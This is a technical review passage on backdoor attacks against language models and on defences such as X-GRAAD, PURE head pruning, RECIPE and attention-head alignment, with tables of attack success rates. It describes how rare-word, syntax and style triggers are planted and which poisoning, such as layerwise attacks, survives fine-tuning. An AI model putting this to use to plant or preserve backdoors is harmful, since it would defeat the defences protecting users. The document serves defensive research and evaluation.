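To measure what each signal contributes, they also ran the defence with attention alone and with gradients alone, against BadNets and RIPPLES attacks on news topic classification. Using both signals gave the lowest attack success rate for all three models and both attacks, with clean accuracy at least as good as using either alone. They did not repeat this comparison on sentiment classification, where a single opinion word can have a large gradient.

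The defence was less reliable on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two newer models based on BERT, where it had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in 11 of 18 comparisons. When BadNets was used to attack DeBERTa on news-topic classification, the ASR was 0.485 with this defence and 0.039 with ONION.

X-GRAAD took 44 to 50 seconds on SST-2 with BERT. RAP, the filter that adds a rare word to each input, took about 27 seconds, ONION about 122, and PURE more than 1,600. The comparison with PURE favours X-GRAAD because PURE repairs the model once, while X-GRAAD has to compute gradients for every new input. If the times cover the 1,821 test sentences, the two methods would take the same total time after about 63,000 sentences.

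### When an ordinary word decides the label

Das and colleagues assume the attacker uses short, rare words, since a reader would easily notice a longer trigger. A token such as "cf" has almost no function in clean text, so altering it does no harm. An opinion word can be hard to distinguish from a trigger with this defence, but it can be very important to the correct classification.

The gradients that He and colleagues published allow a rough test for false alarms. In "this movie is maddening.", the piece "madden" has a gradient of 7.5 and the average over the six pieces is 2.33, so its relative gradient is 3.2, slightly more than the trigger's 3 in the invented example. IMBERT uses the gradient of the loss and X-GRAAD uses that of the label's score, but the factor 1 − p cancels when dividing by the average, so the ratios should be similar. The score can therefore separate the two words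 only through its attention term. If "madden" receives attention of 1.3, it scores only about 1.0. If it receives 2.5, it scores 4.8. That is 31% of all the attention in this input, which has eight tokens including [CLS] and [SEP], but in a sentence of 25 tokens, 10% would be enough. Since some heads in clean BERTs focus on opinion words, a false alarm is more plausible in the longer sentence.

After a false alarm, X-GRAAD might change "maddening" to "maddenxng". No other word in the sentence expresses an opinion, so the model could easily get the label wrong. In a sentence with several negative words, the same change would probably have no effect.

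Das and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but clean accuracy gives an indication. For BERT with BadNets on IMDB, it was 0.913 with X-GRAAD and 0.936 with ONION. If X-GRAAD altered 5% of the clean reviews and this caused the whole difference, almost half of the altered reviews were misclassified as a result. That would be surprising, because one misspelling should rarely change the predicted label of a review of more than 200 words. The defence may therefore have altered more text than the threshold implies.

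Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence of false alarms in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*. Their related defence traces the prediction back through the network to estimate each word's contribution, then masks the words that contribute most. They set the masking threshold so that accuracy on clean validation text would fall by at most two points, but on the SST-2 test set it fell by an average of 7.4. The drop shrank to 1.8 points when they first used another language model, ELECTRA, to exempt sentences without odd-looking words from masking. The filter's false alarm rate depends on the kind of text, however, as it marked 24% of the clean SST-2 sentences as suspicious and 93% of the clean IMDB reviews.

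Li and colleagues also varied how common the trigger words were. With the filter, their defence lowered the ASR on SST-2 by 72 points for rare words, 60 for moderately common ones and 48 for common ones. Common words were also the hardest to handle on news topics, where the reduction was 42 points, compared with 82 for rare words. On IMDB, however, the reduction was larger for common words (46 points) than for rare ones (21 points). Common triggers don't always defeat this kind of defence, but results for a rare trigger like "cf" are a poor guide to how well it will handle them.

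Using several trigger words can also weaken the signal, since they may share the contribution a single word would make. On offensive tweets, the same defence lowered the ASR by 61 points when each text contained one trigger word, but by only 24 when it contained three. X-GRAAD could also be less effective if the attacker repeats the trigger, because altering only the highest-scoring copy would leave the others in place.

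## Removing or evening out suspect heads

Someone who downloads a pre-trained BERT to build a classifier usually can't tell whether it has a backdoor, because they don't know the trigger, have no trustworthy copy to compare it with, and have only clean text for their own task. *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) proposed a repair called PURE for this situation. PURE removes the attention heads that seem idle on clean text and trains the others to spread their attention more evenly. In BERT, it reduced the error rate for most rare-word backdoors to roughly that of a clean model. Most of this reduction came from the more even attention, and there is little evidence that idle heads are the ones that carry the backdoor.

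### Why fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor

Fine-tuning changes a weight only when the change reduces the loss on the user's examples. A rare trigger such as "cf" doesn't occur in them, so the loss doesn't depend on the model's response to it, and the trigger's input vector gets no gradient. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) found that a backdoor's success depends heavily on that vector. The heads' matrices do change, because every sentence passes through them, but only in ways that help with clean text. If the attacker trained the model on the same task, the model already labels clean text well, so there is little loss left to drive further changes.

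Zhao and colleagues inserted one of four rare words into half of the attacker's training examples, then fine-tuned the poisoned BERT on clean SST-2 sentences. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 100% when the attacker's examples also came from SST-2, 99.0% when they came from Yelp reviews and 83.2% when they came from IMDB reviews. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced the ASR to 38.5% for IMDB, but only to 99.1% for SST-2. Layerwise poisoning, which plants the backdoor in every layer, kept the ASR at 86% or above at the higher learning rate.

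Some backdoors are less durable. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted rare-token triggers in three small generative models and fine-tuned them on clean SST-2. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% in one model, from 87% to 4% in another and from 46% to 0% in the third. Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning stayed at 100% in all three.

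Good accuracy on the new task also does not show that the backdoor is gone. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a language model that reveals its hidden instructions when the input's length meets a condition. After the model was fine-tuned on news topics, the attack still worked about 40% of the time, while the model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) lists fine-tuning on clean data as a lightweight remedy that persistent poisoning can survive.

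### How PURE chooses heads

The idea comes from Fine-Pruning, a 2018 defence that removes neurons which are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises its lesson as follows: pruning or fine-tuning alone may not be enough, but the two together can weaken or remove some attacks. PURE does the same with attention heads:

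1. Fine-tune the downloaded model on the clean training set.
2. Run it on clean validation texts and give each head a score for how unevenly [CLS] spreads its attention.
3. Switch off the head with the lowest score and check the accuracy on the validation set. Repeat until accuracy falls below 85%.
4. Return to the downloaded model, switch off the same heads, and fine-tune it with an extra term that discourages concentrated attention.

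The score in the second step is the variance of the [CLS] row of the attention matrix, averaged over the texts. If aⱼ is the weight that [CLS] gives token j in a text of n tokens, the variance is

Var = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)²

The variance of a head's attention weights from [CLS] is 0 when [CLS] attends evenly to all n tokens and 1/n when it attends to only one. In a ten-token sentence, a head that gives one token 0.7 and divides the rest evenly has a variance of 0.044. A head that gives one token only 0.2 and divides the rest evenly has a variance of 0.001, so PURE would remove it sooner.

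As in the removal experiments of 2022, switching off a head also sets part of the skip connection to 0. The fine-tuning in the fourth step may repair this damage. The 85% limit suits SST-2, where a fine-tuned BERT reaches about 92% accuracy. On a harder task where a good model scores 80%, the same limit would stop the pruning at once, so a user would have to choose a lower one. Zhao and colleagues tried limits from 95% down to 55% and found that lower limits could reduce the ASR further but also harm accuracy on clean text.

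### The penalty on concentrated attention

The extra term in the final fine-tuning uses the length of the same [CLS] row. The model minimises

L = classification loss + μ Σₗ λₗ Σₕ ‖aₗₕ‖

where aₗₕ is the [CLS] row of head h in layer l, and ‖a‖ = √(Σⱼ aⱼ²). The length is smallest, 1/√n, when attention is even, and reaches 1 when one token gets everything. With ten tokens, an even spread has a length of 0.32, and a head that gives one token 0.7 has a length of 0.71.

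The factor μ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λₗ adjusts it for each layer. Zhao and colleagues compute λₗ from the average variance of the layer's remaining heads and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so the layer with the least focused heads gets the full penalty and the layer with the most focused heads gets none. This scaling is meant to protect heads that have learned to attend to meaningful words. When they applied the full penalty to every layer, the models were noticeably less accurate on clean text.

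The two parts of PURE work with the same quantity, since

‖a‖² = 1/n + (n − 1) Var

PURE removes heads with low variance on clean text, treating it as a sign of poisoning, and then penalizes variance on clean text in the remaining heads. These steps can be compatible if the penalty makes it harder for any head to concentrate its attention on one token. But the training text contains no trigger, so the penalty can affect attention to the trigger only indirectly, perhaps by shrinking the queries and keys, which would reduce all differences in score. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much attention the trigger receives after the repair.

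### Results by attack

The table gives the ASR in BERT after the user fine-tunes on SST-2. RIPPLe is the part of RIPPLES that penalises opposing gradients. The last three rows come from a BERT that never had a backdoor, tested on the same kinds of altered sentences.

| Attack and attacker's data | ASR, fine-tuning (%) | ASR, pruning only | ASR, penalty only | ASR, PURE | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning / PURE (%) |
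|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, IMDB | 83.2 | 34.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 92.8 / 91.5 |
| BadNets, Yelp | 99.0 | 52.9 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 92.5 / 91.3 |
| BadNets, SST-2 | 100.0 | 46.5 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 91.5 / 90.5 |
| RIPPLe, IMDB | 97.4 | 57.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 92.6 / 91.0 |
| RIPPLe, Yelp | 100.0 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 92.4 / 91.4 |
| RIPPLe, SST-2 | 100.0 | 25.7 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 92.1 / 91.3 |
| Layerwise, IMDB | 98.3 | 21.1 | 83.6 | 14.6 | 92.3 / 90.7 |
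| Layerwise, Yelp | 99.8 | 61.8 | 53.5 | 16.9 | 91.8 / 89.0 |
| Layerwise, SST-2 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 90.0 / 88.9 |
| Syntax, SST-2 | 41.7 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 34.5 | 91.9 / 91.6 |
| Style, SST-2 | 35.4 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 29.5 | 92.3 / 91.7 |
| No backdoor, rare word | 8.3 | – | – | 10.3 | 92.1 / 90.9 |
| No backdoor, syntax | 25.5 | – | – | 30.3 | 92.1 / 90.9 |
| No backdoor, style | 17.8 | – | – | 23.2 | 92.1 / 90.9 |

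After PURE, BadNets and RIPPLe had an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.5% to 14.6%. A model without a backdoor has an ASR of 10.3% after PURE, so little of either attack can have survived. The exception among the rare-word attacks is layerwise poisoning by an attacker with the user's own dataset, for which the ASR stayed at 71.1%, and at 76.2% in DistilBERT.

The syntax and style results look poor partly because even a clean BERT mislabels many of the rewritten sentences. Putting a sentence into a fixed grammatical form or a biblical style damages its meaning. After PURE, the backdoored models were only 4 to 6 points above a clean model that had gone through the same repair, but PURE had itself made the clean model about 5 points worse on these sentences. Simply fine-tuning the backdoored models at the higher learning rate gave an ASR of 33.4% for syntax and 28.2% for style, slightly lower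 than with PURE.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, compared PURE with their own defence. On BERT and SST-2, PURE reduced the ASR from 99.7% to 17.0% for BadNets and from 94.2% to 35.3% for the syntax attack. On Llama2-7B, a much larger generative model, the same attacks still had ASRs of 33.5% and 40.2% after PURE. Jin and colleagues attribute the weaker results against the syntax attack to its trigger, which covers a whole sentence and so doesn't draw attention to any one token.

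Jin and colleagues also ranked the defences differently from Zhao and colleagues. Maximum-entropy training first pushes the model towards undecided predictions to disrupt the backdoor, then fine-tunes it as usual. When Zhao and colleagues tested it against rare-word attacks on BERT, the remaining ASR was between 20.1% and 100%, always higher than with PURE. When Jin and colleagues tested it, the ASR was lower than with PURE in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two teams used different attacks and probably different settings, but PURE's advantage over other repairs is evidently inconsistent.

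### What the pruning adds

For BadNets and RIPPLe, the penalty alone did as well as the complete method, to within 0.9 points. Pruning alone was much weaker and unpredictable. For BadNets with Yelp data, the standard deviation over five runs was 42 points, so pruning removed the backdoor in some runs and left it almost intact in others.

Layerwise poisoning is the only attack against which pruning and the penalty together worked clearly better than either alone. On IMDB, pruning alone left an ASR of 21.1%, the penalty alone left 83.6%, and the two together left 14.6%. The penalty alone also reduced clean accuracy in these models to about 86% or 87%. Zhao and colleagues explain that keeping the low-variance heads increases λₗ in their layers, and the stronger penalty then flattens attention that the classifier needs.

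For ordinary rare-word backdoors, PURE's success is therefore weak evidence that it found the right heads. That evidence has to come from the effect of pruning alone and from the measurements used to choose which heads to prune.

### Why clean text might reveal a poisoned head

The heads behave abnormally only when the trigger is present, and the user has no text containing it. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned heads resemble the dormant neurons that Fine-Pruning removes. If training has turned a head into a trigger detector, the head has nothing to detect in clean text, so it spreads its attention widely.

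Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes from one BERT model. They poisoned it with four rare words in half of the negative IMDB reviews, fine-tuned it on clean reviews, and compared each head's variance on 2,000 texts with and without a trigger. In an example sentence, five of the twelve heads in the last layer put over 90% of the attention from [CLS] on the trigger "bb". One of them, head 6, had an average variance above 0.0035 with a trigger and below 0.0005 without one. The highest possible variance was 0.0039, because the texts had up to 256 tokens. They report a similar pattern for the other four heads.

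These values understate how focused a head may be on clean text, because the variance squares each deviation. If one token stands out and the rest share the remaining attention equally, a variance of 0.0035 means that token has a weight of about 0.95. A variance of 0.0005 still means a weight of 0.36, far more than the token would get if attention were spread evenly over 256 tokens.

More importantly, the measurement indicates only that some poisoned heads have low variance on clean text, while the pruning rule assumes that heads with low variance are likely to be poisoned. Attention from [CLS] in the last layer was also broad in the clean BERT that Clark and colleagues studied, so low variance there is normal. Zhao and colleagues don't compare their poisoned model's variances with those of a clean one. Removing a harmless idle head may reduce accuracy only slightly, but it does nothing against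 the backdoor and uses up some of the accuracy loss that the 85% limit allows.

The rule could also miss many of the heads in which researchers first observed the drift. About half or more of the drifting heads found in 2022 focused on a separator token in clean text. If [CLS] shares that focus, the head has high variance and PURE keeps it. The 2022 test isn't directly comparable, since it counts every token's row and PURE considers only the [CLS] row. Still, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some heads with high variance on clean text respond to the trigger, and give this as one reason for adding the penalty. Their example is head 11 of the last layer, which attends mostly to "bad" in a clean sentence. But they had earlier listed that head among those with low variance on clean text. Both statements could be true if the head seldom focuses this way, but then it isn't an example of a high-variance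 head.

### Six pruning rules

A comparison with randomly chosen heads would test the variance rule directly. Zhao and colleagues did not make this comparison, but *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six ways to choose which heads to prune in BERT, including random choice. Most of them remove heads step by step, with the same 85% accuracy limit as PURE, before a final fine-tuning on clean text.

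| Method | Heads it removes | ASR, syntax (%) | ASR, style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | those whose key matrix has the smallest loss gradient on clean text | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Gradient with sparsity penalties | the same, with two penalties on the weights during fine-tuning | 33.6 | 31.6 |
| Layer-wise variance | those with the lowest variance, from 20% in early layers to 80% in deep ones | 37.4 | 33.0 |
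| Random ensemble | random heads, in several models that predict together | 37.5 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | those with the lowest variance, with some random choices | 35.5 | 28.1 |
| Bayesian | those with the lowest uncertainty over repeated runs with dropout | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuning, no pruning | none | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Higher learning rate, no pruning | none | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| PURE | those with the lowest variance, followed by the attention penalty | 34.5 | 29.5 |

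Gradient pruning had the lowest ASR for the syntax trigger. Reinforcement learning had the lowest for the style trigger, and the Bayesian rule's was slightly higher. All six methods had clean accuracy between 91.0% and 92.8%.

Layer-wise variance pruning did no better than random pruning on either trigger. Random pruning is an imperfect control here because it combines several models and may remove a different number of heads. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that low variance identifies the poisoned heads, at least for triggers without a fixed word.

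The differences between the six rules are small compared with what remains unexplained. Chapagain and colleagues don't report how a clean model does on the same rewritten sentences, so the baseline used here for syntax is the 25.5% that Zhao and colleagues found. Fine-tuning left 16 points above that baseline, and the best rule removed about 10 of them. For style, reinforcement learning beat a higher learning rate by 0.1 points, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 3.8. The pruning-only version of PURE had already reached 27.4%, lower than any of the six rules.

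Even these comparisons are uncertain. The average results for the three methods without new pruning rules (fine-tuning, the higher learning rate and PURE) match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal, which suggests that Chapagain and colleagues copied them. Yet Chapagain and colleagues describe testing on the 6,730 sentences that Zhao and colleagues used for validation, so the old and new figures seem to come from different test sets.

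The name "reinforcement learning" also overstates what the published rule does. With a set probability it picks a random head, and otherwise it picks the one with the lowest precomputed variance. The paper describes no step in which the rule learns from the results of earlier choices, so the rule amounts to PURE's pruning rule with some randomness. Chapagain and colleagues present a shift in the model's [CLS] vectors for clean sentences as a sign that gradient pruning removed the backdoor, but almost any retraining would shift those vectors. They also did not test rare-word triggers, for which attention drift is best documented.

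### A repair that leaves the heads alone

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, tried a repair that doesn't select heads at all. Their method, RECIPE, is for a website that hosts models and doesn't know what its users will do with them. It continues BERT's original training, in which the model guesses missing words in unlabelled text, while shrinking some of the weights:

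L = Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖ + L_PT

Here Wᵢ is the weight matrix of a chosen layer and L_PT is the word-guessing loss. Shrinking the weights weakens everything they do. Training on word guessing then restores what the model needs for ordinary text, which doesn't include the backdoor.

In BERT, Zhu and colleagues applied this only to matrices in the feed-forward networks and kept every other weight fixed, so the heads' query, key and value matrices stayed as the attacker had left them.

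The attacks were NeuBA, POR and BadPre, which corrupt a pre-trained model for any later task. NeuBA and POR train it to produce a fixed output vector for each trigger, and BadPre trains it to guess random words when a trigger is present. The repair used 20,000 texts from books and came before fine-tuning for sentiment, hate speech and news topics. The table gives the ASR of the most successful trigger, averaged over the three tasks. "Neuron pruning" is the more aggressive of two versions of Fine-Pruning that cover all layers.

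| Model and attack | No defence (%) | Neuron pruning (%) | RECIPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, NeuBA | 99.9 | 27.1 | 8.1 |
| BERT, POR | 99.1 | 25.4 | 10.8 |
| BERT, BadPre | 99.1 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| RoBERTa, NeuBA | 100.0 | 66.5 | 12.2 |

The first row shows the paper's headline figure, a fall from 99.88% to 8.10%. Averaged over all six NeuBA triggers instead of the most successful one, the attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 7.3%. BERT's clean accuracy dropped by at most 2.1 points.

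Both parts of the loss are necessary. For BadPre on SST-2, more word guessing without the shrinking left an ASR of 95.5%, which is further evidence that clean training alone doesn't remove a backdoor. Shrinking without the word guessing reduced the ASR to 19.9% but also lowered clean accuracy to 82.6%. Together they gave an ASR of 12.7% and clean accuracy of 90.1%. The method needs little text. With 500 samples it worked about as well as with 20,000, and with five the ASR was 22.6% and clean accuracy 86.2%. It also worked against an attacker who had applied the same shrinking while planting a POR backdoor. Backdoors with phrase triggers were somewhat harder to remove, with an ASR of 23.6% remaining on SST-2.

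These figures don't establish that RECIPE is better than PURE, because Zhu and colleagues did not test layerwise poisoning or triggers based on syntax or style, and PURE's tests did not include NeuBA, POR or BadPre. The results do show that one can disable some BERT backdoors without choosing or editing any heads. This fits the GPT-2 experiments in which early feed-forward networks mattered more than attention. Attention could still play a role, because changing one layer's feed-forward network alters the vectors that later heads receive, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure where those heads attended.

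They also question an assumption PURE borrows from Fine-Pruning, arguing that the neurons least active on clean text may not be the backdoor's. Neuron pruning's weaker results are consistent with this, though they concern neurons rather than heads. Zhu and colleagues then counted the neurons that only poisoned samples activate. In the NeuBA model on SST-2, there were 2,065 before the repair and 1,535 after it, although the ASR had fallen from 100% to about 12%. Most of the trigger-specific activation had survived the repair but no longer decided the label.

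## Triggers spread over many tokens, and generative models

Nearly all the measurements of attention drift in BERT come from triggers of one to three words. A grammatical structure or writing style can activate a backdoor just as reliably as a rare word, but it has no single token for an attention head to focus on. In generative models, even a rare trigger word's attention weight is a poor indicator of whether an attack will succeed. One defence published in January 2026 stopped almost every attack with the trigger "cf", even though average attention to "cf" fell by only a tenth in one model and a quarter in the other.

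### How an attacker makes a trigger from grammar or style

The simplest trigger of this kind is a fixed sentence, as in AddSent. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) instead uses a language model to generate a suitable sentence to follow each input, so the trigger words differ in every poisoned sample. The victim model learns to respond to any sentence that the language model generates.

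Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, proposed grammatical structure as a trigger, because defenders can easily detect inserted text. Their attack, HiddenKiller, is called Synbkd in the TAL experiments. A paraphrasing network rewrites a sentence to fit a template, usually a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop, as in "When the cast sings, the film shines." The attacker then changes the labels and trains the model as usual. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) explains that the attack uses this template because it is the rarest of the twenty most common structures, which makes poisoned samples clearly different from normal ones.

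The rewriting can destroy the meaning. In Kim and Lee's *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a question about a car's average speed turns into "If a car travels 120 miles in two hours, it's an average per hour." Their clean Llama2-7B refused 33.0% of the rewritten instructions, but only 3.2% of those with "cf" inserted. When the attacker's goal is a refusal, some of the apparent success may therefore come from instructions that make no sense. This can't explain the success of their other backdoor, which makes the model abusive, because the clean model was never abusive. The backdoored model was abusive in 96.3% of its answers to rewritten instructions.

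Chapagain and colleagues describe style triggers, which are created by using the style-transfer model STRAP to rewrite text so that it resembles the Bible or poetry. BGMAttack instead uses a chat model such as ChatGPT to rewrite the text, and that model's typical phrasing becomes the trigger.

### Why a test for one captured token may miss them

The 2022 test finds the token with the largest weight in each row of the attention matrix. Suppose a head gives each of the six tokens of a trigger sentence a weight of 0.13 in every row, and gives [SEP] 0.20. The trigger sentence gets 78% of the attention, but [SEP] has the largest weight in every row, so the head looks like an ordinary separator head.

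Adding up the weights solves this problem when the trigger is a fixed sentence, but doesn't help with a syntax trigger, which covers the whole sentence. This may also be why TAL barely improved syntax-based attacks. A suitable measurement would compare the rewritten sentence with a paraphrase that has ordinary syntax, in both clean and backdoored models.

A syntax trigger may still draw attention to particular tokens. The comma and the word that opens the clause, such as "when" or "if", are the most regular parts of the template, and a head could detect the structure from them. However, the 2022 study grouped commas with the separator tokens, so a shift in a head's attention from [SEP] to the comma would not have looked unusual.

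### One-way attention in generative models

Unlike BERT, a generative model such as Llama2 applies a causal mask, which sets Aᵢⱼ to 0 whenever j > i, so no token can attend to a later one.

This changes the result of the 2022 test. If the trigger is token p in a text of n tokens, only n − p + 1 rows can give it any weight, so the share of rows that focus on it cannot exceed

(n − p + 1)/n

In Kim and Lee's example, "cf" is the 15th of 19 words. If each word is one token, the limit is 5/19, or 0.26, so no head could pass the 0.6 threshold that Lyu and colleagues used for most of their BERT models. Counting the tokens of the model's answer, which all come after the trigger, raises the limit, so the same head could pass or fail depending on the length of the answer.

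The baseline for average attention also changes. If attention is spread evenly over 20 tokens, each token in BERT receives an average weight of 0.05. Under a causal mask, the first token receives 0.18 and the 15th receives 0.017, because early rows spread their weight over fewer tokens. Many heads in generative models also use the first token as an attention sink. A trigger at the start of a prompt may therefore receive a lot of attention even in a clean model.

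In BERT, the trigger can alter the vector of every token, including [CLS] at the front. In a generative model, it influences only later tokens, so those before it keep exactly the vectors they would have had without it. The trigger affects the output by influencing the last position of the prompt, which predicts the first word of the answer, or the positions of the answer itself. It can do this without causing drift across most of the prompt.

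### Heads that become unusually alike

In a study that first appeared in November 2025 and then at AAAI-26, Jin and colleagues proposed a sign that doesn't depend on a single token. They state that attention becomes more dispersed when the trigger grows from a word to a sentence. They report no measurement of this dispersion, and their evidence is that PURE, the head-pruning defence, works less well against longer triggers.

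Jin and colleagues treat similarity between attention heads as a sign of a trigger. On ordinary text, heads pick up different features. They argue that when a trigger provides an easy clue to the label, many heads rely on the same tokens, so their attention patterns converge.

To measure this in Llama2, they took the part of each head's attention matrix in which generated tokens attend to the prompt. This avoids rows that come before the trigger. They then wrote the entries of each part as one long list and compared pairs of heads by cosine similarity:

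cos(P, Q) = Σᵢ PᵢQᵢ / (‖P‖ ‖Q‖)

Suppose there are ten prompt tokens and one generated token, and two heads each give 0.7 of their attention to one prompt token and divide the rest evenly among the other nine. The similarity is 1 if they focus on the same token and 0.11 if they focus on different ones. Two heads that spread their attention over the same six trigger tokens in the same proportions also score 1, so the measure can detect a response that the 2022 test would miss. But two heads also score close to 1 if they attend evenly to the whole prompt or both use the first token as a sink.

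The table gives the 99th percentile, the similarity that only 1% of head pairs exceed. The composite attack combines several inserted phrases.

| Trigger in backdoored Llama2 | Clean samples | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Syntax (HiddenKiller) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| Composite (CBA) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

The rise was largest for the syntax trigger. Jin and colleagues describe the lower values as those of clean models, but both columns come from backdoored models. Without results from a clean Llama2 on the same rewritten sentences, we can't rule out that the rewriting itself makes heads more alike. That explanation is less plausible for the rare word, which hardly changes the input. Jin and colleagues did not publish these similarities for BERT.

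### Aligning the suspicious heads

Jin and colleagues use the similarity to choose heads for repair. Each head gets a safety score:

S = 1 − [α · (highest similarity to any other head) + (1 − α) · G/G_max]

G measures how sensitive the model's loss is to the head's output, and G_max is the largest G in the model. The gradient term is meant to protect harmless heads that happen to resemble one another. The preprint by Jin and colleagues sets α to 0.7 and counts a head as suspicious if S is below 0.3 and safe if S is above 0.7.

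With these settings, the gradient term offers little protection. A head with a similarity of 0.99 to another head counts as suspicious once its G exceeds about 2.3% of the maximum. A safe head must have a similarity below 0.43 to every other head. Two harmless heads that share an attention sink could easily count as suspicious.

The repair has two steps:

1. Alignment computes the average attention matrix Ā of the safe heads and trains the suspicious heads to minimise Σₕ ‖Aₕ − Ā‖², while the safe heads stay fixed.
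2. Head-wise fine-tuning trains the model on a few clean samples, with a learning rate of 0.0002 for safe heads, 0.000005 for suspicious ones and a rate in between for the others. The suspicious heads therefore change slowly and are less likely to relearn the backdoor.

Alignment pulls every suspicious head towards the same matrix, so it should make these heads more alike, even though they were suspected because they were similar. The average of many different attention patterns is also likely to be fairly even, so the repair may work much as PURE's penalty does, by reducing concentrated attention. Its success would therefore not confirm that similarity between heads drives the backdoor.

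The defender needs a poisoned sample but doesn't need to know the trigger. The system monitors incoming texts and, when one makes the heads unusually alike, uses that text to find the suspicious heads. PURE uses only clean text, so the new method has an advantage in the following comparison.

| ASR after PURE / after alignment and fine-tuning (%) | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, news topics | Llama2-7B, SST-2 | Llama2-7B, news topics |
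|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 17.0 / 11.2 | 18.2 / 9.9 | 33.5 / 25.6 | 37.0 / 28.1 |
| Synonyms (NWS) | 20.2 / 15.5 | 18.7 / 14.3 | 28.4 / 18.3 | 35.0 / 23.0 |
| Exclamatory sentence (Cbat) | 28.2 / 20.4 | 27.2 / 20.8 | 39.5 / 23.1 | 44.8 / 23.5 |
| Syntax (HiddenKiller) | 35.3 / 15.7 | 33.7 / 11.4 | 40.2 / 20.2 | 43.6 / 30.5 |
| ChatGPT rewriting (BGMAttack) | 29.5 / 21.7 | 28.1 / 19.4 | 35.5 / 23.1 | 46.9 / 24.4 |

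Jin and colleagues' method had lower attack success rates (ASRs) than PURE in all twenty comparisons, and in BERT its advantage over PURE was largest for the syntax trigger. But maximum-entropy training, which doesn't examine attention, did better than their method in five of the twenty.

After PURE is applied to BERT, the attack success rate is higher for syntactic triggers than for rare words. This is weak evidence that attention disperses, because even a clean model treated with PURE mislabels many of the rewritten sentences. Jin and colleagues don't report how a clean model does on their own test sentences.

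Alignment provides most of the protection. Against the syntax trigger in BERT on SST-2, alignment alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.0%, but it reduced clean accuracy from 89.3% to 81.1%. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 67.3%. Combining the two left an ASR of 15.7% and a clean accuracy of 90.0%.

It is less clear whether the method needs to choose the right heads, because Jin and colleagues did not try aligning random ones. In the preprint, the ASR fell steadily as they raised the suspicion threshold and so aligned more heads. This would also happen if the choice of heads mattered little, and random pruning had already worked as well as variance-based pruning against syntax triggers.

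The attacker's goal also affected the results. In Llama2 and Mistral-7B, another generative model, the method had a lower ASR than three rival defences in all six tests where the trigger forced a refusal, but in only one of the six where it changed the tone of the answer. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change of tone spreads over the whole answer without producing concentrated abnormalities in attention.

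### Attention that outlasts the backdoor

Kim and Lee applied the 2022 head test to models that follow instructions. Their defence, MB-Defense, is for a developer who trains such a model on data that an attacker may have poisoned. It has two stages:

1. The developer adds four triggers of their own, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", each in 1% of the training examples and each paired with a meaningless series of words. After training, the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers partly produce each other's outputs.
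2. The developer fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, with and without these four triggers, and rewards it for preferring the normal answer to the meaningless one. Since the model treats the triggers similarly, it should also stop obeying the attacker's.

In the test, the attacker had poisoned 20% of the examples, and "cf" made the model refuse to answer.

| | Attention to "cf", before / after | ASR, before / after (%) |
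|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.37 / 0.28 | 87.6 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 / 0.43 | 42.2 / 0.0 |

Attention fell by 24% in Llama2 and 10% in Qwen3, while the ASR fell by 98% and 100%, respectively. The repaired Qwen3 still gives "cf" more attention than the backdoored Llama2 did, but the trigger never works on it, so no single attention threshold could separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones here.

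Kim and Lee conclude that the defence suppresses attention to the trigger, so the model can disregard it. That is hard to reconcile with an attention weight of 0.43. The heads may still pass on the trigger's information while later parts of the network no longer turn it into a refusal. Similarly, most of the neurons that only poisoned samples activate were still active in BERT after the RECIPE repair.

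The share of heads that passed the test also fell, to about 20%. Kim and Lee don't say which heads the average weight covers. If it covers only the heads that passed, the trigger's total attention fell by more than the table suggests, because fewer heads passed. Kim and Lee also don't give the threshold α or discuss the causal mask.

They also don't report how much attention "cf" receives in a clean model, or how much a harmless odd string receives, so some of the remaining attention to "cf" may be attention that any odd string would receive. A control from another part of their study is consistent with this. In Llama2 after the first stage, they measured how much of the change in the final layer's vector lay in the directions in which "cf" moves it. For the refusal backdoor, the share was 46.7% for the developer's triggers and 43.8% for the harmless string "zxfv".

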